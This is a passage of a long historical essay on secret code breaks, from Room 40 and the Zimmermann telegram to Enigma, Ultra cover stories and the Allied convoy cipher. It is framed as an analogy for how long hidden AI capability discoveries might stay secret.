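# What the history of secretly exploited code breaks implies about hidden AI capability advantages

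## What a secret code break is, and how one was used in 1917

A code break is the ability to read messages, or to forge signatures, that a code or cipher protects, without getting the key from its owner. Governments have broken other people's codes for centuries and have usually kept the breaks secret, sometimes for decades, while acting on what they read. Much of this has since become public through opened archives, lawsuits and memoirs, which give an unusually full record of how long a valuable technical secret can last.

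In 2026, AI models that their makers had not released to the public found weaknesses in cryptographic systems, and a company or a state might prefer to keep such a finding to itself. The record of secret code breaks can help us judge how long a decisive AI discovery could stay secret and whether anyone would notice, because it covers more than a century and AI is too young to have many cases of its own.

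The same two roles recur from case to case. The *holder* is the state, agency or company that has a break, flaw or capability and keeps it secret. The *target* relies on the broken system without knowing it is broken. The holder often uses a *cover story*, a false but believable explanation of how it came by its knowledge.

### Codes, keys and how they fail

A cipher is a rule for replacing or rearranging the letters of a message, and a key is the secret setting that distinguishes one user's version of the rule from another's. A code replaces whole words. The sender and receiver have the same codebook, a kind of dictionary, and the sender transmits the group of letters or digits printed beside each word.

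The German navy of 1914 used both at once. According to a HistoryNet article, its codebook gave 63940 or OAX for the word *Oktober*. A clerk looked up the word, wrote down OAX, and then swapped those letters for others according to a key, so the radio message might contain JVM instead. An enemy who had the codebook but not the key would look up JVM and find nothing, or find the wrong word. Codebreaking, or cryptanalysis, means recovering the text without the codebook, the key or both, usually by finding patterns that remain in the encrypted message.

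Breaks have four main sources. One is weak mathematics. The number of possible keys is a poor guide to a cipher's strength. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. Ostwald (2023), in *Cryptographic design flaws of early Enigma*, points out that this is far more than Germany's Enigma cipher machine had (about 10²³), yet anyone with patience can break the letter-swapping cipher, because a common letter's replacement is equally common in the coded message.

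A reasonable idea for a cipher machine can also be weakened by how it is built. Enigma's engineer, Willi Korn, added a reflector, which sent the electric current back through the same wheels a second time. He expected the second pass to make the machine stronger, but it meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself. Ostwald judges that Enigma would have been harder to break without the reflector.

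Careless use can also expose a code. American Heritage's *Tales From The Black Chambers* recounts how the postmaster of New York intercepted a Confederate letter in December 1863. The writer had enciphered everything except two words in the middle, "reaches you". Three army cryptographers guessed that the whole phrase was "before this reaches you", and from those few letters they worked out the rest. Finally, someone may plant a weakness on purpose, as in the rigged machines that the Swiss company Crypto AG sold for decades. Capturing a codebook is a separate case, because the code itself may have been good, but it has often given codebreakers their start.

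Four dates matter most when comparing secret breaks. The first is the end of the break's *useful life*, which runs from the break until the target stops using the system, for whatever reason. The holder's advantage is then gone. The *target's discovery* is when the target learns that its system is broken. *Rediscovery* is when someone else independently finds the same weakness. *Public disclosure* is when the break becomes generally known. These events can happen in almost any order, and some never happen. A target may routinely retire a code without ever learning that an enemy was reading it, or may learn of the break years before any newspaper does.

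### Room 40 and the holder's dilemma

Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking section in the First World War, was named after its quarters in the Admiralty's Old Building. It owed its first successes to luck. On 26 August 1914 the German cruiser *Magdeburg* ran aground in fog off what is now Estonia. Her crew burned some secret papers and threw others overboard, but forgot a codebook in a locker in the captain's cabin, where a Russian officer found it. Russia kept a copy and sent the original to London, where it reached the Admiralty on 13 October. The codebreakers needed until early November to work out the letter substitution that the Germans used on top of the code. *Room 40*, Steven Czak's entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes two more lucky finds from the first months of the war, a codebook from a German merchant ship off Australia and another that a British trawler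 brought up off the Netherlands.

The Admiralty almost immediately faced a problem common to every holder of a secret code break. The break is useful only if the holder acts on it, but each action gives the target a reason to suspect it. Room 40 plotted the bearings of radio signals and read what messages it could, which gave it a daily picture of where the U-boats were and which Allied ships lay in their path. According to Czak, the few officials who knew of this feared that trying to save every threatened ship would alert the Germans, who would then change their methods. Others questioned the point of intelligence that nobody could use. Both concerns were reasonable, and no rule settles which should prevail. The holder can limit how often it uses the knowledge, or arrange for the target to see another explanation for its actions.

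Rationing can harm people who know nothing of the secret. On 14 December 1914 Room 40 read a German request for air reconnaissance that pointed to a sortie against the English coast. The message named no objective, and the Admiralty placed its squadrons to catch the raiders on their way home. On the 16th the Germans shelled Hartlepool, Scarborough and Whitby, killing more than 100 civilians, and then escaped in the mist. Angry Britons wanted to know where the navy had been. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, later wrote that he had to "bear in silence the censures of our countrymen", since revealing how close the British ships had come would have led people to ask how they knew where to wait. That silence still affects accounts of the raid. Czak's entry describes it as a raid that Room 40 failed to detect, whereas HistoryNet reports that Churchill had the decrypt two days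 earlier.

### A telegram on American cables

In January 1917 Germany was about to resume unrestricted submarine warfare, in which U-boats sink merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones. Its leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war, so the foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, instructed his envoy in Mexico to offer an alliance if it did. Mexico would get financial support and German consent to reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, and its president would be asked to invite Japan to join.

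It was hard for Germany to send such a message across the Atlantic because Britain had cut the German cable on the first day of the war. But President Woodrow Wilson's adviser Edward House had arranged for the State Department to carry German coded messages on American diplomatic cables, according to a Washington Times (2012) review of the historian Thomas Boghardt's book on the affair. The Americans did not know what the messages contained and trusted the Germans to act in good faith. They also did not know that the line passed through London, where Room 40 was reading both German and American messages.

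The German Foreign Office later traced the telegram's journey almost hour by hour. Its report appears in translation in *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in an in-house journal of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency. The American ambassador in Berlin received the coded text at three in the afternoon on 16 January. He asked what it was about, and officials told him that it concerned the Allies' reply to Wilson. It went by Copenhagen to Washington, where the State Department delivered it to the German embassy on 19 January. The embassy in Washington and Berlin shared a recent code, number 0075, which the legation in Mexico did not possess. So the embassy deciphered the message, put it into an older code, number 13040, and sent it on to Mexico by commercial telegraph the same day. (HistoryNet's account, from 1990, has the telegram going by way of Sweden.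 The German report had the office's own files behind it and is the better witness.)

Room 40 thus had an early copy, in code 0075, taken from an American line, but could hardly use it. Publishing it would have shown Germany that Britain was reading its codes, and giving it to Wilson would have shown the United States, a neutral country whose help Britain badly wanted, that Britain was tapping American diplomatic traffic. The text was also incomplete. The early decrypt in Foreign Office Historians' *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017) has blanks and question marks, and it lacks the offer of American territory, the part most likely to enrage the American public.

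### The copy from Mexico

Captain Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, solved all three problems by obtaining the version that the Washington embassy had forwarded, through a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office. It was in code 13040, which Germany had used in parts of the Americas since 1907. Room 40 had long since recovered most of that code, so the codebreakers could now use this version to fill the gaps. Because the embassy had given its message a new date and heading, anyone who saw the text would conclude that it had leaked somewhere between Washington and Mexico, well away from London.

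Hall then waited. The United States broke off relations with Germany on 3 February, and if it had also declared war, Britain would not have needed to show the telegram to anyone. It had still not done so by 22 February, when the British gave the text to the American ambassador in London, Walter Page, with the cover story that it came from Mexico. It is unclear whether Hall had permission. HistoryNet says he did, but Shurtleff, in *The Zimmermann Telegram*, another review of Boghardt's book, says he acted without consulting the War Cabinet or the Foreign Office.

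The Americans added a cover story of their own. Their government got the German embassy's coded message from the Western Union office in Washington and sent it to London, where an American embassy official deciphered it with keys that Room 40 supplied. Wilson could then say truthfully that his own people had obtained the telegram and deciphered it. When senators asked for details, the government replied that it could say no more without endangering lives.

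American newspapers published the text on 1 March, and many readers thought it was an Allied forgery. If Berlin had denied it, that doubt might have lasted, and Britain could have answered it fully only by exposing Room 40. Zimmermann instead acknowledged that he had written the telegram, so Britain did not have to reveal its source to prove the text was genuine. Nobody has given a satisfying reason for his admission.

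The United States declared war on 6 April. How much the telegram contributed is disputed. *The Zimmermann Telegram* concludes that the telegram hastened a war that the submarine campaign would probably have caused anyway.

### How the target explained it

Two days before that declaration, the German Foreign Office finished its inquiry into the leak. The report, written while the code break was still secret, is a rare record of a target's reasoning about whether its code had been broken. The office reasoned carefully but wrongly concluded that it had not been.

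The investigators thought the Americans could not read code 0075, because the published text was dated 19 January, and anyone who had read the message on its way from Berlin would have printed 16 January. They also doubted that the Americans had pieced together code 13040 from intercepted messages, perhaps with British help. A text recovered that way should have had gaps, but the published one was complete, including the names Texas and Arizona, which took up several code groups each. And if the Americans had the whole codebook, the investigators reasoned, they would surely have published the serial number and the ambassador's signature too, to silence those who called the telegram a fake.

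That left the investigators with treason as the explanation. Twelve officials at the Washington embassy had access to the cabinet holding the deciphered text, and the investigators worked out which of them had been alone with it. They took the American remark about endangered lives as evidence of a traitor. They had also noticed that the combination lock on the codebook cabinet was worn and that nobody had changed the combination since 1902.

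The investigators didn't know that much of this evidence came from the other side. The date that cleared code 0075 was there because Hall had obtained his copy in Mexico, and the Americans had invented the claim that lives were in danger. But the report also shows how much a target will mislead itself without the holder's help. In an embassy with a dozen clerks and an old lock, there is always a human explanation for a leak, and it is easier to believe than that strangers have rebuilt a codebook from intercepted messages alone.

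But the break was useful for only a limited time. According to NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), a formerly secret internal history, publicity over the telegram set off a cipher crisis in Germany during 1917, in which the German army tested the Foreign Office's main cipher and broke it. If that is right, Germany came to distrust the cipher because its own army had more or less rediscovered the break, although the official inquiry had just blamed a traitor. After the armistice the Foreign Office switched to the one-time pad, which encrypts each message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. No one can break it if the users follow the rules. The British could read nothing that the German delegation sent home from the Paris peace conference of 1919.

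### The secret comes out, 1919 to 1927

Room 40 closed in 1919, and the Admiralty meant to keep its history secret, but men who had run the war soon began to disclose it. Lord Fisher, formerly the navy's professional head, alluded to the solving of naval ciphers in a 1919 book. In *The World Crisis, Volume 1*, Churchill (1923) went much further and told the story of the *Magdeburg* codebook and the years of German naval signals it had made readable. In November 1925 a magazine printed Page's description of how the Admiralty had solved the Zimmermann telegram. Sir Alfred Ewing, the first head of Room 40, lectured on its work to an audience of 1,500 in Edinburgh in December 1927, and the Admiralty asked the next day why he had not sought permission. The Admiralty kept trying to prevent disclosure. A 1932 newspaper report, Papers Past's *Messages Decoded*, mentions that the publisher of a book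 on Room 40 had held it back for four months at the Admiralty's request.

The public learned of the naval code breaks in 1923, about nine years after they happened, and of the Zimmermann telegram break after less than nine years.

The public hardly saw the most damaging disclosure at first. In August 1925 Amos Peaslee, a New York lawyer, called on Hall in London. Peaslee's clients had lost property in the Black Tom explosion, an act of sabotage near New York in 1916, and hoped to make Germany pay. Hall, who had retired from the navy, led him to a file of more than 10,000 decrypts, and within a few days Peaslee had picked out 264. Admirers of Hall later wrote that he had official clearance. NSA argues that he did not, because it all happened so quickly and Peaslee seems to have worked over a weekend in Hall's own house. In March 1927 Peaslee filed the decrypts as evidence with the commission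 in Washington that was hearing the claims, which gave Germany access to them.

German officials hinted that they would call the papers forgeries. Hall then offered to have the codebreakers repeat the work in front of Peaslee, starting from the original coded telegrams, and Germany dropped its objection. NSA suspects that the hint was a trap to draw out this offer. Either way, Hall had now confirmed what he had worked hard to hide in 1917, that the British had read the codes rather than bought or stolen decoded texts. The German Foreign Office therefore knew of the break by then at the latest, ten years after the telegram.

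Churchill's book may well have prompted the German navy to order Enigma machines, but the navy was interested in them before he wrote it. The inventor, Arthur Scherbius, applied for a patent in February 1918 and demonstrated a prototype at the naval office in Berlin that spring, where officials tested samples of its output and were highly satisfied. A common account says that British disclosures drove Germany to Enigma. *Why some intel should remain secret (2018)*, a post on a university teacher's blog, says the Germans were "completely oblivious" until Churchill's book and the Royal Navy's official history came out in 1923. The order of events gives this account some support. The German navy ordered ten trial Enigmas in December 1924, according to Crypto Museum, and then a batch of fifty, which Ostwald dates to August 1925 and Crypto Museum to January 1926. But the machine went into serial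 production in 1924, which is enough to explain why the navy ordered it then.

NSA makes a bolder claim about the army, that the decrypts directly led it to strengthen Enigma and tighten the secrecy around it. On 28 March 1927, two weeks after Peaslee's first filing, German army cryptologists called a hasty meeting with Enigma's manufacturer to add a plugboard, a panel of cables that swaps letters before they reach the wheels. They also put the design under a wartime secrecy law. NSA states the link more confidently than its evidence supports. It acknowledges that the captured German papers never mention the decrypts, so it is inferring the link from timing. Two weeks is very little time for a legal filing in Washington to reach Berlin and change the design of a cipher machine, and the manufacturer had already applied for a patent on a similar plugging arrangement in August 1926. NSA also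 found no sign of a cipher crisis in the navy in 1927.

The Foreign Office had the most reason to be shaken, since many of the decrypts were its own messages. After 1927 it spent heavily on codebooks and one-time pads, over 200,000 Reichsmarks by 1933. Its chief cryptologist, who had already rejected Enigma twice as insecure, rejected it again in 1928. At a meeting in February 1928, the army chose the final plugboard for its Enigma. It picked a version with far fewer possible settings than the two earlier ones because it was easier to operate, and everyone at the meeting knew it was the weaker design. The finished machine entered army service in June 1930, and Polish codebreakers were reading it from 1932.

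## Enigma: read from 1932, public in 1974

Polish codebreakers began to read the German army's Enigma messages at the end of 1932, about two and a half years after the finished machine entered service. Germany investigated the machine's security several times and found evidence that foreigners had read its messages, but kept using it until the end of the Second World War. The wider public learned of the break in 1974, when a retired British officer published a book about it.

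When an Enigma operator pressed a key, current ran through the plugboard and a set of turning wheels and lit a lamp under the substitute letter. The wheels moved with every keystroke, so the substitution kept changing. Sender and receiver had to begin from the same settings, which they took from printed lists and usually changed every day. Each network, such as the air force's or the U-boats', had its own lists.

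The Germans expected their enemies to capture machines, and relied on the settings to keep messages safe. An enemy could steal or buy a list of settings and read the traffic until the list ran out, or work out each day's settings from the messages and perhaps go on reading for years. German investigators took the first danger very seriously and mostly dismissed the second.

### From Warsaw to Bletchley Park

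According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, the Poles worked out the wiring of Enigma's wheels from intercepted messages and a few documents that a spy had supplied. They then built copies of Enigma and linked several of them into a device called a bombe, which tried out possible settings far faster than people could. Deutsch's *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret* says they read three quarters of all Enigma messages in 1937. But the bombe could not cope with changes that Germany made in 1938, and it was still of little use when Germany invaded in September 1939. By then, Poland had given its methods and copies of Enigma to Britain and France.

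The British worked on Enigma at Bletchley Park, a country estate north of London, and the resulting intelligence became known as Ultra. Harry Hinsley joined the staff as a student and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence. In *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993) recalls that the staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944. They regularly read German air force messages from the spring of 1940. The German navy was more careful, and they read its messages only from June 1941, after British ships had captured lists of settings from a weather ship and a submarine.

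### Hiding the source

As its first cover story, Bletchley Park disguised the decrypts it sent to the War Office and the Air Ministry as reports from an invented spy called Boniface. Campbell notes in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* that Churchill, by then prime minister, kept using the name throughout the war. Deutsch explains that he did so because German intelligence, if they came across the name, would assume he was relying on a brilliant agent.

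The drawback of Boniface was that commanders did not much trust agents. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly top-secret article in an NSA journal, says that commands would not believe and use the material until the codebreakers told them it came from Enigma. More people therefore had to know the secret, and Britain concentrated on controlling what they did with it.

Small detachments called special liaison units carried Ultra to the commands. Group Captain Frederick Winterbotham, who organised them, later set out their rules in his book. Macfilos (2021), a blog whose author's father did intelligence work in the Royal Air Force, quotes them. Under these rules, an officer of the unit took each message by hand to the commander or a designated member of his staff. Once the recipient had read and understood it, the officer took it back and destroyed it. Recipients could not pass on or repeat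 an Ultra message. Britain encrypted the messages with one-time pads so that nobody could break them as Bletchley Park was breaking Enigma. The units were so thorough that, according to Deutsch, the files of armies and army groups contain no Ultra records.

The Americans accepted the same discipline. Under the U.S. Army's (1943) agreement with Britain, field commanders would receive this intelligence only through special channels and under special security rules. General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, set the terms for Eisenhower's commands in Europe in *Letter from G.C. Marshall to General Eisenhower, March 15, 1944* (Marshall, 1944).

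Before acting on an Ultra message, a commander needed a second source that would explain his actions, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a radio bearing on an enemy transmitter. If none existed, the Allies often created one.

They did this most systematically in the Mediterranean, where decrypts gave the sailing times and routes of ships supplying the German and Italian armies in North Africa. Before attacking a ship, the British sent an aircraft or a submarine to where it would sight the ship. Its crew, who did not know why they were there, reported the sighting by radio. The Germans and Italians intercepted the report, and the attack followed. Hinsley says commanders did this for every ship they sank. By his account, the enemy came to believe that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft.

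Hinsley was recalling events from fifty years earlier, so "every ship" may be an exaggeration. But the British certainly sank enough ships to need an explanation. In an earlier lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) puts the loss at 45 per cent of the cargo that sailed for Africa in October 1942.

The Atlantic needed a different cover story, because there the British at first used decrypts to steer convoys away from U-boats, and a staged sighting could not explain why a convoy failed to appear. The Germans could notice that more and more U-boats at sea were finding fewer and fewer convoys. So the British spread a rumour that they had radar able to detect even a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. They told their pilots to repeat this rumour if the Germans interrogated them, and they let captured U-boat men write home.

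Britain deceived an ally as well. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, London sent Moscow regular summaries of German plans and said they came from senior German officers by way of Switzerland. The British knew from Enigma that Germany was reading Soviet ciphers, so they feared that anything they told Moscow about the source would soon reach Berlin. The cover story failed without their knowing it, because for a time in 1943 a Soviet agent at Bletchley Park was passing the decrypts themselves to the Soviet embassy in London.

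### The Coventry story

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers wrecked the centre of Coventry and killed more than 500 people. Once Ultra became public, a story spread that Churchill had known the target in advance and let the raid go ahead to protect the secret. Campbell calls the version in Anthony Cave Brown's *Bodyguard of Lies* (1975) possibly the most notorious of the conspiracy theories about Ultra. In another version, Ultra gave five hours' warning.

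The evidence is against the claim that Churchill suppressed a warning about Coventry. N. E. Evans examined the air intelligence in 1976 and concluded that Ultra gave notice of a large raid, and of the radio messages that would show it was about to begin, but "made no further contribution". A student essay, Napoleon vs Wellington's *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?*, quotes this finding. Hinsley answered Cave Brown in an appendix to the official history, and in his 1992 lecture he found "no substance" in claims that Ultra had been of any value during the Blitz. That goes a little further than Evans, since notice of a large raid has some value, but if Ultra did not identify Coventry as the target, Churchill had no warning to suppress.

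The story is also implausible. Britain had radar and listened to the bombers' tactical radio, so it could have explained an alert air defence without risking the Enigma secret. Protecting Ultra had less dramatic but better-documented drawbacks. John Stubbington, whose history of Bomber Command the same essay quotes, calls the route intelligence took from Bletchley Park to Bomber Command "impossibly slow", and a decrypt about the next day's target is useless if it arrives after that day.

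### What the Germans found in Poland

Germany had good reason to doubt Enigma's security from the first weeks of the war. Meyer, working from captured German papers and post-war interrogations, describes what German cryptanalysts found after the conquest of Poland in 1939. Captured Polish documents included decrypts of German messages, and other papers showed that two mathematics students from Posen had drawn exceptionally large salaries. Polish prisoners said outright that their service had broken Enigma.

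None of the prisoners could explain how the Poles had broken Enigma. The young mathematicians who had done the work had escaped, and the officers whom the Germans questioned over the next few years were too senior to know the details. Because of a quarrel between offices, the army's cipher office kept the captured papers and told Wilhelm Fenner, the chief cryptanalyst of the armed forces high command, only that they clearly showed Enigma had been broken. Fenner never saw the papers, and even after the war he was unwilling to state as a fact that the Poles had succeeded.

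The Germans reviewed Enigma and found a weakness in the way operators sent the starting position of the wheels at the head of each message. They reckoned that an enemy would need either a special deciphering machine or a very long run on punch-card equipment to exploit it. They doubted that the Poles had gone to so much trouble, but the Poles had built such a machine. In early 1940 Germany changed the procedure anyway and raised the number of plugboard cables from six to ten. Its experts had discovered that others used to read Enigma, but after these changes they were convinced that nobody still could, and they considered the matter closed.

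### The fourth wheel

The worst setback for the Allied codebreakers came from a German precaution. In February 1942 the U-boats in the Atlantic began using an Enigma with a fourth wheel, on a new network called Triton, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages until December. The German navy kept adding complications to limit the damage if the enemy captured machines and papers, which it assumed would happen, but it did not know that the fourth wheel had stopped the Allies from reading its messages.

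By Hinsley's figures, U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941. Bletchley Park then began to read naval Enigma with little delay, and the average fell to 120,000 tons for the rest of the year. He cites an estimate that decrypts saved about 350 ships in that half-year. Losing access to Triton did less harm at first than it might have, because most U-boats had gone to attack unconvoyed ships off the American coast. When they returned to the convoy routes in the autumn, shipping losses rose steeply.

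Deutsch gives a comparison that a German analyst might have found interesting. During two months in the summer of 1941, while the British were reading naval messages with captured settings, U-boats attacked only one of about fifty North Atlantic convoys. In May and June 1942, when the British could not read Triton, a single group of six U-boats found five of six westbound convoys. But the U-boats' move to American waters came at almost the same time as the new wheel, and so many other things were changing that the figures would have been hard to interpret. (Deutsch himself, writing before most of the records were open, has the fourth wheel arriving in March 1943. Ratcliff, Hinsley and Meyer all put it in early 1942.)

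The ten months also show that codebreakers can easily lose a break even when their cover stories hold. The German navy nearly ended this one through routine improvements to its encryption, which the Allies could not prevent by tightly controlling who received the intelligence.

### The inquiries of 1943 and 1944

StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a history of the spy war mentions that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered several investigations of Enigma. In 1943 the German navy reviewed its U-boats' meeting points at sea and found that for about a week in August, Allied forces had turned up at every one. By then the Allies were using decrypts to attack U-boats as well as to evade them, and Meyer concedes that they did not always arrange a convincing sighting first as cover.

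The same month, an agent in the US Navy Department warned the Abwehr, German military intelligence, that the Americans were reading the U-boats' orders. The Abwehr considered him its best agent in Washington. *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book, says that the U-boat command logged the warning but that little action followed. According to Meyer, the navy left the question open and preferred to blame radar and treason.

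The Germans had other leads. An Allied prisoner in North Africa told his interrogators about a huge "park" of punch-card machines that Britain and the United States ran jointly. This was probably a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, but nobody followed it up. In a camp in Hamburg, two captured Polish officers confirmed that their service had read Enigma for years before the war, but the German cryptanalyst who went to question them "did not bother to get details". The Italians, who rather looked down on cipher machines, also warned that the Allies seemed to be reading German messages. Hinsley says the Germans dismissed their warning.

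In March 1944 the Allies sank a supply tanker at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean without a proper cover story. This set off another crisis in the German navy, which gave each U-boat its own settings. The navy conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943. But it assumed they had captured or bought everything they needed, including a codeword known only to an officer on each boat.

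One investigator, a lieutenant named Frowein, did conclude that Enigma was insecure. The German navy told him to study its security in 1944, and within a few months he showed that an enemy who could guess 50 letters of a message could recover the key. The navy decorated him and ordered changes to the wheels, but the changes came too late to matter.

Ratcliff and Meyer interpret this evidence differently. Ratcliff stresses that German intelligence officers stubbornly believed Enigma was secure, many of them for decades. Meyer thinks that from 1943 the Germans behaved as if they knew of a large, mechanised attack on it. The air force's chief signals officer had called Enigma only 50 per cent secure in late 1942 and had banned operational orders by radio. Later the services divided their traffic among more and more keys and moved important messages to landlines and couriers. Meyer also points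 out that senior officers expressed much more confidence in Enigma under interrogation in 1945 than the army had recorded in its own war diary.

The two accounts are consistent if the Germans mainly feared that somebody was betraying the settings. They could then have taken every precaution on Meyer's list and still trusted the machine. Meyer himself concludes that they never learned the truth, since they never made the simple changes that would have stopped the Allies from reading their messages.

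### Why investigators kept clearing the machine

Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, examines the German navy's surviving investigations and finds their methods flawed. The investigators refused to take obvious signs seriously and blamed the leaks on Allied agents and, above all, superior radar. The British had been encouraging both explanations.

The experts' tests of Enigma were also unrealistic. The armed services did not let the cryptanalytic offices monitor real German traffic, so the experts studied an ideal machine in the hands of ideal operators. Real operators used stock phrases and sent the same message on several networks, and Bletchley Park depended on such habits. Meyer remarks that after eighteen years of reading German messages, the Poles knew far more about how Germans used their cipher machines than the German experts did.

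*German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) shows that the high command's cipher office recruited some of the country's best mathematicians, including Ernst Witt and Wolfgang Franz, and used them to check German systems as well as to attack foreign ones. But Germany had six major cipher organisations, which cooperated little. As a result, the navy apparently did not know about the captured Polish papers, and the high command did not know about the warning from Washington. A 1940 order from Hitler had restricted secret information so tightly that no one office held both pieces of evidence.

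Two further causes seem important. First, German cryptanalysts believed that the best Allied cipher machines were unbreakable and put little effort into attacking them, so they had little experience of how such an attack might succeed. The Allies, by contrast, set up teams to attack their own ciphers. Second, some German experts were judging their own work. Fenner had helped develop the plugboard that he and his colleagues later trusted to keep the traffic safe.

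Ratcliff concludes that Enigma failed less because of a technical flaw than because the whole German intelligence system failed. This makes it harder to say how much credit the Allies' precautions deserve. Hinsley thought they had worked very well, but Meyer warned his NSA colleagues that the Germans' continued use of Enigma does not show that Allied security was good. Word of the break got out through Polish prisoners, an agent in Washington and careless attacks at sea. The cover stories probably mattered, but mainly because they gave German investigators something else to believe.

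### The cipher nobody doubted

Germany also used the Lorenz machine, which enciphered teleprinter traffic, for messages between Berlin and its senior commanders. Lorenz was more complex than Enigma, and the British built Colossus, the first operational electronic computer, to help them read its traffic, which they called Tunny. The Germans never lost confidence in Lorenz, although Bletchley Park was reading large numbers of its messages.

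Meyer attributes this to tighter secrecy. Probably fewer than 100 people knew what the codebreakers were learning from the traffic. Commanders who received the intelligence could assume it came from Enigma, so no one needed to tell them about Lorenz. The decrypts were usually about a week old and more useful for strategy than for ambushes, so few operations could reveal that Lorenz had been broken.

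Another explanation is that the Germans' trust in a machine seems to have depended more on what they knew had happened to it than on how strong it was. No Polish prisoner had ever told them that Lorenz was insecure, and the Allies captured no Lorenz machine until after Germany surrendered. Captures alarmed the Germans a great deal. When they lost a different teleprinter cipher machine in North Africa, they stopped trusting it with secrets, even though the Allies found it much harder to break than Lorenz and were not reading it.

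### The silence after 1945

More than ten thousand people knew the Ultra secret. They had sworn never to reveal it, and almost all of them kept it for nearly thirty years. According to a Macfilos article, its author's father would say only that he had been "in the Royal Air Force doing intelligence work".

Deutsch, who looked into the reasons for the secrecy in the 1970s, found that people most often mentioned the Soviet Union. The argument was that if Moscow learned how much Britain had read, it would improve its own ciphers, and some of the techniques were still valuable. But Moscow already knew, because its agent had supplied it with decrypts, and Meyer reports that the Soviets had asked the British about their success with Enigma as early as 1942. Britain did not learn about the agent until after the war, so its officials may have held this view sincerely. They could also still hope to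 protect the methods, even if the Soviets knew that Britain had read Enigma.

Deutsch also gives two political reasons. Officials worried that the defeated countries would use Ultra as an excuse for losing, and that critics in Moscow and the West would accuse Britain of disloyalty for keeping it from an ally. Both worries were more pressing in 1945 than in 1965.

Popular histories often add that Britain gave or sold captured Enigmas to other governments, particularly former colonies, and kept quiet so that it could read their messages. People who repeat this claim rarely name a country, a date or a document, and Deutsch does not include it among the reasons for the silence. The motive would have been strong, and machines were plentiful, since Germany had probably built more than 30,000. According to Meyer, though, West Germany did not go back to Enigma, and its foreign ministry chose another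 machine. Britain may well have read some countries' Enigma messages after the war, but that would not show that it handed out the machines or stayed silent for that purpose.

Habit probably explains more of the secrecy in the later years than any of these reasons. Campbell points out that the British government would not admit until 1980 that its Secret Intelligence Service existed in peacetime, though the service was by then about seventy years old. Officials who would not admit even this were unlikely to volunteer the story of Enigma, whether or not anyone could still say what harm disclosure would do.

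### How it came out

Captain Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, argued in a 1970 book that the Allies could not have read naval Enigma regularly, because they would never have kept quiet about such a triumph. He had talked to many of his former opponents since the war and came away sure that the cipher had been safe.

Three years earlier a book published in Poland had described the Polish break. Former German officers dismissed it as "wishful thinking", Ratcliff writes, and historians did not follow it up. In 1972 John Masterman published an account of how Britain had controlled German spies, releasing it in the United States to get around the Official Secrets Act. It did not mention Ultra, but a careful reader could infer that Britain had a very good way of checking whether Germany believed the spies. In 1973 Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who had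 worked with the Poles, described the break in detail. His book was in French, and Deutsch says that few people in Britain or America paid attention.

Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* came out the following year and caused a sensation. He wrote from memory and made many mistakes, and Bertrand was the better source on how Enigma was broken. But Winterbotham was a former insider writing in English, and he described what Ultra had done for British and American commanders. Other authors were close to publishing, so the secret would not have lasted much longer without his book. German codemakers finally accepted that they had been wrong to think Enigma was secure. They learned of the break at about the same time as the public, 42 years after it was first achieved and 29 years after the war.

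Britain began to release the decrypts in 1977, and the first volume of Hinsley's official history appeared soon afterwards. Details of the Lorenz break took longer to come out. The government released photographs of Colossus in 1975 without explaining what the machine had done, and Hinsley could speak openly about Lorenz traffic by the early 1990s. Britain did not release the codebreakers' full technical report, written in 1945, until 2000.

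## Three wartime breaks that were discovered or printed: the convoy cipher, the Cairo attaché and Midway

Germany broke Allied codes too. In 1942 and 1943 its navy read the cipher that guided Atlantic convoys, and its army in North Africa received decrypts of an American officer's reports from Cairo. The Allies discovered both breaks when they read German Enigma messages and found their own information in them.

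Meanwhile, the United States was reading Japan's main naval code. A Chicago newspaper strongly implied this on its front page in June 1942, but Japan apparently never concluded that its code had been broken.

### The convoy cipher

From 1941 the British and American navies used Naval Cypher No. 3 for messages about Atlantic convoys. Like the German navy's code of 1914, it disguised codebook groups, in this case with numbers from a separate table. The German navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, broke the cipher in March 1942, according to The Independent's *Revealed*. The Naval Historical Society of Australia estimates that the B-Dienst was reading 80 per cent of the messages by December. In early 1943 it sometimes had convoy orders 10 or 20 hours before the ships carried them out.

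American naval codebreakers wrote a history of the episode at the end of the war, which the website HyperWar has transcribed. One chapter, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, attributes the compromise to heavy use. Every convoy needed a sailing telegram, a route, a meeting point with its escorts and a rendezvous for stragglers, all in standard forms. With so much traffic, clerks kept reusing the same stretches of the tables. The Germans had the codebook, so they could usually read part of a message once they had three messages disguised with the same stretch, and sometimes two were enough. The call signs also showed who a message was for, which gave a good idea of its subject.

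U-boat command used the decrypts to place lines of submarines across a convoy's path. In March 1943 it had a group called Raubgraf waiting off Newfoundland for convoy HX 229, which it expected to sail north-east. The Allies had ordered the convoy to turn due east instead. A few hours after taking up the hunt, Raubgraf was ordered to head east at high speed, although no U-boat had yet seen even smoke. A description from the time, quoted in the American history, called the attack on HX 229 and a second convoy nearby "the greatest success yet achieved against a convoy". The Allies lost 120 ships that month, though many would have been lost even without the decrypts.

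### How the Allies recognised their own messages

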